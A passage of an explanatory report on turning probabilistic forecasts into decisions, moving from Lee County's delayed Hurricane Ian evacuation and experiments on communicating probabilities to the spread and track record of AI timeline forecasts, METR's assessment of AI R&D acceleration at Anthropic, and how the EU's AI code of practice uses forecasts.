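| Monday, 7 p.m. | Peak surge of 4–7 feet in Lee County, 10–15 around Tampa Bay | E-mailed a draft evacuation order to staff |
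| Tuesday, 7 a.m. | 5–10 feet by 8 a.m. | Ordered out Zone A and part of Zone B |
| Tuesday, 11 a.m. | 8–12 feet | Had added the rest of Zone B, and added part of Zone C by 2 p.m. |
| Tuesday, 11 p.m. | Tropical-storm winds arrive | Had asked people to be in shelter by 8 p.m. |
| Wednesday, 3:05 p.m. | Ian's eye reaches the county | |

Either of Sunday night's probabilities was high enough to call for evacuating Zone A under the chart, and the chance of 6 feet was at least four times the threshold. Five counties farther north issued evacuation orders on Monday. In Lee County, the island city of Sanibel advised its residents to leave that day without waiting for the county. WINK News' *Some in Lee County say they felt less informed about Ian* (2022) reports that at 6:07 p.m. a county commissioner posted on Facebook that an announcement about Zone A would come at 7 the next morning.

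The order came 32 hours before landfall, but people on the islands had only 16 hours before winds reached 40 miles an hour. At that speed the county advised against driving on bridges, which were the only way out. A 2010 study estimated that emptying zones A, B and C would take 20 hours. A later study, cited by WGCU, estimated 36 hours for Zone A alone. To finish before the winds arrived, the county would have had to start by 3 a.m. on Tuesday under the shorter estimate and by 11 a.m. on Monday under the longer one.

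Nobody knows how many lives an earlier order would have saved. On Tuesday the shelters were less than a fifth full, so many people stayed at home even after the order. But some had been waiting for the order. Kathrine Morong, a Zone A resident, had already packed when it came, but then had to drive through the storm and could find no room nearby, according to the Miami Herald's *SW Florida residents in Ian’s path had about a day’s warning*.

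### Counting the uncertainty twice

In the county's log, officials attributed the delay to "uncertainty in storm track" and missing surge data, according to Fox 4's *The Evacuation Investigation*. County manager Roger Desjarlais said on Tuesday that officials had considered an evacuation order on Monday, but "given the uncertainty of the path, the timing just wasn't right."

The surge probabilities already included the uncertainty about the path, because the hurricane centre calculates them from many simulated versions of a storm, each with a different track, speed and size. Ian's chance of bringing 6 feet of water was 40 to 49 percent, instead of nearly 100, largely because the storm might have gone elsewhere. An official who sees that number and then waits because the track is uncertain counts the same uncertainty twice, which in effect raises the threshold without anyone deciding to. The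 complaint about missing surge data also seems inconsistent with the probabilities published on Sunday night.

On Monday Desjarlais also made light of the forecast cone, the area on the map that the storm's centre will probably pass through. Lee County had been in the middle of the cone a couple of days earlier, and Desjarlais called that "the best place to be" because the storm would never follow the forecast exactly. The centre is still the most likely place for the storm to hit, even though a storm seldom hits it exactly. If a county has 40 miles of coast and the typical error in the landfall point is 100 miles, its chance of a direct hit is 16 percent when it is at the centre of the forecast and 10 percent when it is 100 miles along the coast from there.

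### The county's defence

Ian was difficult to forecast. It was moving roughly parallel to the coast, so a small change in heading would move the landfall a long way, and the highest surge forecast rose from 7 feet to 12 the day before landfall (WUSF (2023), reporting the hurricane centre's review). Guthrie argued that moving everyone would have taken 48 hours, and that the forecast track still ran well north of Tampa 48 hours before landfall. John Renne, who studies evacuations at Florida Atlantic University, said in *Evacuation orders, safety, and Florida’s hurricane culture* (The Christian Science Monitor) that the decision seemed reasonable. If Ian had continued towards Tampa, extra cars from the south could have blocked the roads that people there needed.

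The late rise in the surge forecast explains the late orders in zones B and C well, because their thresholds start at 8 or 9 feet. It doesn't explain the delay for Zone A, where the 4 to 7 feet in Sunday night's forecast was enough. Guthrie's argument relies on the central track, but the chart used the chance of a surge, which can be high far from that track. PolitiFact also found that the place where Ian came ashore stayed inside the cone throughout that Sunday.

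In its after-action report, the county maintains that the timing of the orders "aligned with the County's pre-existing plans". Its critics can't easily prove otherwise, because the plan set the event, the threshold and the action, but not how soon the county had to act once the threshold was passed. The chart "does not address timing issues", according to the note under it. Desjarlais could therefore accept the thresholds and still call them "a place to start".

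### Binding rules and discretion

The plan left the decision to the incident commander, who was to consult other officials. The county replaced the plan in December 2024 but kept this flexibility. The opening page of Lee County (2024) calls the new plan "general guidelines, which can be modified" by emergency staff, and adds that it creates no legally enforceable duty.

Flexibility makes sense when an order affects hundreds of thousands of people, because evacuations can themselves kill, and a chart written years earlier can't allow for a blocked motorway or the danger of driving at night. Releasing aid money automatically, as the UN fund does in Nepal, is a much smaller step. People also study Ian because it went badly. If the county had evacuated every time the chance of 6 feet of water was about 45 percent, the water would have stayed below 6 feet after more than half of those evacuations.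 At exactly 10 percent, it would have stayed below 6 feet after nine in ten.

But the planners had accepted those false alarms when they chose 10 percent. Leaving the decision open lets an official reverse that choice under pressure, when evacuating has a certain cost and the flood might not happen. What officials are blamed for also changes. After Irma, Florida's leaders criticised unnecessary evacuation, and after Ian they had to answer for delay. A rule fixed in advance protects the public from these swings and protects an official who orders an evacuation for a storm that then turns away.

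A compromise is to make the order automatic unless a named official stops it and records why. The English flood managers in Dale and colleagues' scheme could overrule a forecast in this way. Recording a reason isn't enough, because the reason in Lee County's log, "uncertainty in storm track", sounds good but was already part of the forecast. Officials should therefore be allowed to stop the order only for reasons that the forecast leaves out, such as a closed bridge. The rule also needs a deadline, such as sending the order within three hours unless someone stops it.

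The announcement that a forecast has passed the threshold could be automatic even where the evacuation order is not. In its after-action report, the county recommends telling the public which thresholds could lead to an order. If residents of Zone A had heard on Sunday night that the forecast had passed their zone's threshold, people like Morong could have left on Monday.

### What experiments have found

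In laboratory experiments, people have mostly made better decisions with probabilities than without them, but forecasters have often kept probabilities from the public for fear that people would misuse them.

In *The Effect of Probabilistic Information on Threshold Forecasts*, Joslyn, Pak and colleagues (2007) asked participants to forecast wind speeds and decide whether to issue an advisory for winds above 20 knots. For half of the forecasts, participants also had a chart showing the probability of such winds. Without the chart, they issued too many advisories when the chance was below 10 percent and too few when it was above 90 percent. The chart reduced both errors. Each person worked with and without the chart, so differences between people can't explain the result.

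Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, ran three experiments in which participants managed an imaginary road company. They could pay to salt the roads or risk a larger penalty if the roads froze. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a temperature. When forecasts became less accurate, participants who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act, and seeing the probability reduced this reluctance. Advice on whether to salt did not improve decisions by itself, but advice and a probability together gave the best results.

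In a 2006 online survey of Americans, described in *Understanding the Use of Forecast Uncertainty Information in Decision Making*, Morss, Lazo and Demuth asked 1,465 people to act as the manager of either a reservoir or a fruit crop. Protection would cost $10,000 or $20,000 and prevent a loss of $100,000, so on average it was worth buying when the chance of damage exceeded 10 or 20 percent, respectively. The analysis left out 232 people who gave the same answer to every forecast. Most of the rest were more willing to act as the probability rose, but at a 40 percent chance of damage, 37 percent of the reservoir managers and 25 percent of the fruit growers still did nothing. Doubling the cost of protection hardly changed the answers, which suggests that few people were comparing costs with losses.

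Professionals also tend to choose high thresholds. In a German survey of emergency managers, about 30 percent said they would start preparing for a storm at a 50 percent chance, and about 35 percent at 70 percent. *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts through a dialogue* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports this survey and describes an online system that showed emergency managers probabilities up to 48 hours ahead. Many managers used it during two severe storms in October 2017, some before the weather service had issued its first notice. Of 100 users surveyed, 88 wanted to keep it. The use during the storms shows that managers looked at the probabilities in real emergencies, but not that they made better decisions with them.

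A game that students play for small rewards can show whether people understand a probability, but not what an official will do with it. A student who salts the roads unnecessarily loses a few points and doesn't have to explain the decision to voters. Players also make dozens of decisions and can learn from them, whereas a county manager may face only one storm like Ian. The survey reached a much broader group than students, but its losses were imaginary, which may be why doubling the cost made so little difference.

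Dormady (2022) came closer to the real task by comparing emergency managers with a university sample on a real storm, Hurricane Rita, although the participants' careers did not depend on their answers. Because the outcome was known, the experiments could show whether an evacuation decision would have been right. Officials with the fullest forecast data were more likely to order evacuations early, which would have given their communities 17 to 23 more hours. Lee County had about that long between its first order and the arrival of the winds.

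### Common misreadings

Many people take the central line on a forecast map for the forecast itself. On the Tuesday morning before Hurricane Ian, when Lee County was already under a hurricane warning, commissioners in neighbouring Collier County agreed to pray for Tampa Bay. Craig Fugate, a former head of the US disaster agency, told the Miami Herald that news organisations make this worse by gathering in one city. Fundel and colleagues advise designers not to emphasise the median on a graph, because it can draw attention away from the spread. Their own system's wind-speed charts left out the median.

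Others take a low probability as a "no". Fundel and colleagues suggest comparing it with the usual chance, for instance by saying that a storm is five times as likely as normal for the season. The comparison has to include the actual probabilities, because a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 percent is also fivefold and may not justify action.

People can misread even a numerical probability if they don't know what it refers to. A 30 percent chance of rain means that it rains on 30 out of 100 days with that forecast, but many people think it means rain over 30 percent of the area or for 30 percent of the day. Someone who expects rain for part of the day will think the forecaster was wrong if the day is dry.

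Verbal probabilities are even easier to misread. People understand "likely" differently, and the same person may read it differently depending on how common or severe the event is. On the Monday before Ian, the hurricane centre's advisory described a life-threatening surge as "possible" along much of the coast. The chance of at least 6 feet of water in Lee County was then over 40 percent, but a resident could easily have taken "possible" to mean a few percent.

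Officials often worry that people will take a range as a sign that the experts know nothing. Two Japanese mayors, for example, objected to getting two sets of figures for the Nankai Trough earthquake. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They used facts such as unemployment and migration figures. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when it was in words instead of numbers. However, the experiments used uncertain facts about the present, not forecasts that called for action.

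Showing people a range may also have little effect on their decisions. In the American survey, 59 percent of people made the same decision whether they saw a single value or either of two ranges around it. Many had already allowed for error, since 72 percent of the fruit growers protected their crop when the forecast low was one degree above freezing. A range therefore seems unlikely to cause panic, but people still have to decide for themselves what to do.

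### How readers misread *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes month by month how AI systems might take over AI research and become far more capable than people. Many readers took the year in the title as a firm prediction. When the group later published longer timelines, some news reports treated this as a retreat from that prediction. In January 2026 the forecasters clarified that 2027 had been roughly the most likely single year and that they had never been confident of it. Their median dates were later.

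The most likely year can be well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. This invented forecast shows how, and also what happens to it if the first year passes without the event:

| Year of arrival | Chance at the start | Chance after 2027 passes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 0% |
| 2028 | 14% | 17% |
| 2029 | 11% | 13% |
| 2030 | 9% | 11% |
| 2031–35 | 25% | 30% |
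| After 2035 | 25% | 30% |

At the start, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the capability arrives in some other year is 84 percent. The median is the end of 2030. If 2027 passes without the capability, the median moves to 2032, even though the forecaster has learned nothing else. A newspaper could report that the forecaster has pushed the date back by more than a year.

The AI Futures Project had also changed its model, so its later dates reflected a real change of view. But readers who knew only the most likely year couldn't tell how large that change was. The title and the detailed story probably fixed 2027 in people's minds too firmly for any table of probabilities to fully correct. An official who wants to use such a forecast should ask for the chance of arrival by each of several dates, since a trigger can use those numbers directly.

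### Wording for a minister

Suppose a minister has to approve the opening of the river town's shelters. The three flood models still give 2, 10 and 40 percent, and the minister has already agreed to the midpoint rule. An adviser could write:

> The chance that the river will pass 4 metres at the town bridge by Friday night is between 2 and 40 percent, depending on which of three models is right. In a normal week at this time of year it is 1 percent. The models differ on how quickly rain reaches the river, and we don't know which is best. These figures already allow for uncertainty about the storm's path, so that uncertainty is not a further reason to wait. Under the rule you approved in March, we open the shelters when the midpoint of the range is above 15 percent. The midpoint is now 21 percent, so we advise opening them. We must start by noon today to finish in time. The river will probably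 stay below 4 metres, but that would not make this decision a mistake.

Each part has some evidence behind it:

| Part of the message | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An exact place, height and time | People misread "30 percent chance of rain" when they don't know what the 30 percent refers to (Fundel and colleagues) |
| Numbers for the range | Uncertainty in numbers costs less trust than uncertainty in words (van der Bles and colleagues) |
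| The chance in a normal week | A comparison helps people take a small probability seriously (Fundel and colleagues) |
| Uncertainty already allowed for | Lee County gave the uncertain track as a reason to wait |
| The agreed threshold | Many people did nothing at 40 percent when the threshold was 10 or 20 (Morss and colleagues) |
| Advice beside the probability | The two together gave the best decisions (Joslyn and LeClerc) |
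| A deadline | Lee County's chart had thresholds but no timing |
| A warning that the flood may not come | Probabilities kept people more willing to act after forecast errors (Joslyn and LeClerc) |

The sentence about the models has the weakest support. The experiments used ranges around a single forecast or fact, so they don't show how a minister would react to models that contradict each other. A minister might pick the model that suits them. The agreed rule limits this danger by fixing how to combine the models before anyone knows their results. If the minister wants a single number, the adviser can give 21 percent, provided they also explain that it is the midpoint of a range from 2 to 40 percent.

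## How wide AI timeline forecasts are, and how good they have been

The minister's adviser had three forecasts of one event, a river passing 4 metres, but few published forecasts of AI progress describe exactly the same event. Their central dates range from 2027 to 2116. Forecasters use four main methods: surveying AI researchers, pooling the guesses of a crowd, modelling the computing power that AI will need, and extrapolating measured trends.

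### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Half gave the number of years until an event would be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely to have happened. The others gave the probability that it would happen within three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

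The survey covered two events. "High-level machine intelligence" exists once machines can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. The average forecast gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. "Full automation of labour" exists once machines can do the same for every occupation, and the average forecast gave it a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. Both definitions are about what is feasible, not what employers adopt.

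An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time, yet the forecasts are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations first had to consider four particular jobs, including surgeon, and name one that machines would take over last. Another is that only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

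The forecasts also depended on the form of the question. People who gave years put a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. That gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast since the 2022 survey, from 2060 to 2047.

Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. Suppose one researcher is fairly sure of 2030, another of 2045 and a third of 2150. Averaging their dates gives 2075, but averaging their probabilities, as Grace and colleagues did, gives a median of about 2045.

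### Forecasting crowds

Metaculus is a website that collects and scores forecasts from the public. Its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). To score the question, the site had to define AGI by specific tests, and this definition is easier to meet than many others.

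Crowd forecasts reflect news sooner than yearly surveys do, and Metaculus has a good record on short-term questions. Distant questions are harder for real-money markets, because traders must tie up their money until the question is settled. Few people trade on these questions, so someone with a stake in an AI company could move the price.

According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now forecast ordinary questions at least as well as the best people. Researchers don't yet know how much of this skill carries over to other kinds of question, such as when something will happen for the first time.

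### Models based on computing power

A compute-based model estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI system with the capability in question, often starting from an estimate of how much computation a human brain does. It then projects when a developer could afford that much. If the requirement is $R$ times what the largest training runs use now, and the available amount grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait in years is

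$$T = \frac{\log R}{\log g}$$

Sarma and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. If it grows 4.5 times a year, each tenfold increase in $R$ makes the forecast date about a year and a half later, so estimates of $R$ that differ by a factor of a million give dates about nine years apart. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the same difference in $R$ would put the dates about 34 years apart. This is one reason timeline forecasts have long tails of late dates.

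The best-known model of this kind, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, gave a median of around 2050 for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses using newer trends put the central date around 2030. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop in which AI does part of the work of AI research, so $g$ itself grows. The last stretch, from AI that helps researchers a little to AI that can replace them, may then take only a few years.

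### Extrapolating measured trends

The trend forecasters use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI system's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon reached three hours in April 2026. A forecaster estimates how fast the horizon doubles, decides how long it must become, and calculates when it will reach that length.

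Both inputs, the doubling time and the required horizon, are open to dispute. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required horizon from three years of work to one.

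If we start from three hours in April 2026 and assume 2,000 working hours in a year and a constant doubling time, the old inputs give April 2031 and the new ones give mid-2029. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Both of his medians are earlier than the corresponding dates from this simple calculation, partly because his model lets progress speed up.

In August the team added another method, described by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It starts from how much faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. If the speed-up is now $u_0$, the automated coder needs a speed-up of $u_1$, and the amount above 1 doubles every $d$ months, the wait in months is

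$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{u_1-1}{u_0-1}$$

The first row of the table uses Kokotajlo's median values, and each of the others changes one or two of them.

| Speed-up now | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | 20 times | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 32 times | September 2028 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | 20 times | May 2029 |
| 2 times | 10 months | 20 times | February 2030 |
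| 4 times | 3.5 months | 20 times | May 2027 |

The 1.2 is the top of the range METR measured in a study of programmers. METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The 4 comes from a survey of staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Choosing one figure over the other can move the forecaster's date by two years.

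The team members' overall forecasts for the automated coder, all from August 2026, show how much judgement remains even when people share a model and the same data:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

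The forecasts' early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are forty years apart. Most of the disagreement is about how long the capability might take if the trend breaks, rather than how soon it could come if the trend holds.

### Why the dates are so far apart

On 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that his personal guess was about a 50 percent chance that AI companies would automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). That date is 18 years earlier than the survey's 2047.

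| Forecast | Made in | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, occupations | October 2023 | Machines could do every job better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Survey, tasks | October 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Metaculus | Early 2026 | An AI system passes the site's tests for AGI | About 2033 |
| Compute models with newer trends | 2025 | Transformative AI | Around 2030 |
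| Kokotajlo | September 2026 | AI does the whole of AI research | End of 2028 |

The gap exists partly because the forecasts are about different events. AI research happens mostly on computers, while "every task" includes wiring a house and performing surgery. Another reason is that the survey's respondents had not seen the AI systems of 2024 to 2026.

Differing views about the feedback loop account for more of the spread. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up AI research, which would bring forward everything that depends on it. Grace and colleagues asked whether such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and the median answer was "even chance". The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that companies go as fast as technically possible, so a forecaster who expects shortages, regulation or a pause should give later dates.

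Experts disagree widely even when they answer the same question. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) have regularly surveyed 339 experts since June 2025 for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

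### How the forecasts have done

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but many forecasts of smaller steps have reached their target dates. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on four AI tests. They expected the best system to solve about 13 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, and it solved about 50 percent. They also underestimated progress on a test of general knowledge, but overestimated it on a test of how well image recognition resists deliberate interference.

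In the most recent scoring, which covers 18 months of forecasts, the writer Benjamin Todd found that superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months took between six and eighteen months.

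| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
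| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's. Todd had given the mathematics problem a 7 percent chance of being solved by December 2027. The experts on the panel had given it 10 percent by 2027, so they considered this possible, but the median forecast in the 2024 survey of researchers was off by nearly thirty years.

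Scoring forecasts before their deadline biases the results towards finding that forecasters underestimated progress. By October 2026, a forecast of 32 percent for the end of the year had already proved too low, but nobody could yet show that any end-of-year forecast was too high. Todd's median forecast for the AI companies' revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out to be too high. The questions also overlap, because faster progress in AI raises most of the scores at once, so six forecasts that were all too low are closer to one large error than to six independent ones. Still, the gap between 94 percent and 32 percent is too large to blame on timing.

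Todd's early forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress, which Todd attributes to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so Todd often chose a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't fully allow for the way test scores grow. At low scores, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, because both double the score, so a system that has just begun to score at all may be close to a rapid rise. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately after that.

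The AI Futures Project has also graded its *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. By August they put it at 70 to 90 percent. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

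### What a good score leaves open

The date when AI reaches a given capability depends on how fast it is improving and how far it still has to go, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other. Suppose two people both expect METR's time horizon to keep doubling every four months from three hours in April 2026. One thinks that automating AI research requires a horizon of a month of work and forecasts it for March 2028, while the other thinks it requires a hundred years of work and forecasts it for August 2031. Until 2028, their forecasts of the time horizon will score the same, and neither will know who is right about the requirement.

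Revenue is an even less direct measure. Customers' willingness to pay for AI is evidence that the systems do useful work, but revenue also depends on prices, sales and competition. Todd expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and sees none, even though the companies' revenue passed the superforecasters' figure five months early.

Mathematics offers the strongest reason to trust the tests. Todd had expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and solving problems that nobody had solved. AI closed that gap within months. But computers can check proofs, so developers can train AI on whether its answers are right. Much of research, such as deciding which question is worth a year's work, can't be checked so quickly.

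So the record is a reason to doubt forecasts of slow progress over the next year or two, especially from people with no special knowledge of AI. An official can't use it to work out how many years to subtract from 2047. The forecasters who gave the earliest arrival dates were closer on the speed of progress, but the record gives no other support for those dates.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

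The feedback loop was mostly theoretical until METR sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

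METR's estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many AI tests into a single score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

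METR guesses that AI causes about 80 percent of the present acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in computing power is not the explanation, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

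The assessment changed forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment persuaded many other people to shorten their timelines.

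Less than six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo had told the Senate that the median was the end of 2028. An official with a rule tied to the median would have seen that date move by a year or more between two monthly meetings.

Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80 percent of a doubling on a multiplicative scale ($2^{0.8} \approx 1.7$). If the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3, neither of which would surprise METR, the same calculation would give 1.2 or 2.4. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the fastest of the three, gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

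The team responded to this surprise by keeping only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Like Bayesian weights, this filter favours the best-fitting runs even if none of them is right. Here it removes nearly all the futures that were likely under the model, and the team has not yet worked out why the model was wrong.

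They also tried five simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because most of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's data. An error in how Anthropic measures its progress would shift nearly all the dates together.

Even if the team's dates are right, the effects on society may come later, because a capability can exist inside one company long before it changes the economy. Sarma and colleagues note that American factories took two to four decades to gain much from electricity. They add that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old delays may not apply.

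The forecast dates depend on how well test scores predict performance on real-world work. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and Lorica considers it unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. If choosing good experiments is mostly open-ended, AI could double its pace on the tests while human researchers remain essential. Lifland and colleagues expect skill at choosing experiments, which they call research taste, to improve along with AI's other skills, and their 2027 date depends on that improvement.

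Evidence may become harder to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR and Anthropic already disagree somewhat about existing models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. This problem can affect capability triggers as well as forecast triggers.

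### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast of AI progress can change AI progress, an effect social scientists call reflexivity. If investors read that AI will soon do most office work, they may put more money into chips and data centres, which brings the date forward. Sarma and colleagues count investment as useful evidence because investors risk their own money. But if the investors formed their views by reading timeline forecasts, their investment partly reflects those forecasts and isn't fully independent evidence for them.

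A forecast can also prompt action that delays what it predicts. In the Senate, Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about half their computing power on AI research, and suggested cutting that share to, for example, 10 percent. If Congress imposed such a cut and AI research was still not automated in 2030, it would be hard to tell whether the forecast had been wrong or the cut had caused the delay.

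When a rule depends on a forecast, the forecast can affect its own accuracy. Suppose a licensing rule takes effect when the forecast chance of a capability arriving within three years passes 30 percent. The actual chance is 40 percent without the rule and 15 percent with it. A forecaster who announces 40 percent triggers the rule, which lowers the chance to 15 percent. If the forecaster anticipates this and announces 15 percent instead, the rule does not take effect and the chance remains 40 percent, so no forecast can be correct.

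The opposite can happen if the policy speeds AI up. Suppose a government will start a crash programme if the forecast reaches 30 percent, and the programme would raise the chance from 15 percent to 40. Either number would then be correct if the forecaster announced it, because announcing 40 percent would trigger the programme and announcing 15 percent would not.

The usual solution is to forecast what would happen if the rule did not take effect. Lifland and colleagues do something similar when they assume no deliberate slowdown. In the licensing example, the forecaster can then announce 40 percent and the rule can take effect without contradiction. But once the rule is in force, nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so the forecasts that matter most can't be scored. Alexander also lists conditional forecasts as an open problem for AI forecasters, so their good record on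 ordinary questions doesn't yet show that they could supply the probability the rule needs.

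## AI rules and proposals that act on forecasts

The European Union asks AI companies for timeline forecasts but does not require any action when a forecast passes a set threshold. Several proposals from 2026 would restrict AI development when the forecast risk is too high.

### The forecast in the EU's code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI models. A code of practice sets out one way to meet these duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. The Commission has confirmed that the code is adequate.

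A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks and notifies the EU's AI Office of it. The company defines tiers for these risks and, under Measure 1.1, must estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows the estimate to be either a range of dates or a probability distribution. The company must justify its estimate and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

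Suppose a company's strongest model is in tier 2 for help with biological weapons. The company might estimate a 10 percent chance of reaching tier 3 within six months and a 50 percent chance within 14 months. It must report this estimate, but Measure 1.1 sets no date or probability at which the company has to slow down or the AI Office has to step in. The stronger safeguards apply once a model reaches the next tier, so capability triggers them.

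Measure 1.1 also lets companies use joint forecasts. A taskforce of companies that signed the code discussed pooled industry forecasts in March 2026. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports no decision about these forecasts at the July meeting. As with weather and climate models, pooling would not remove a bias that the companies share.

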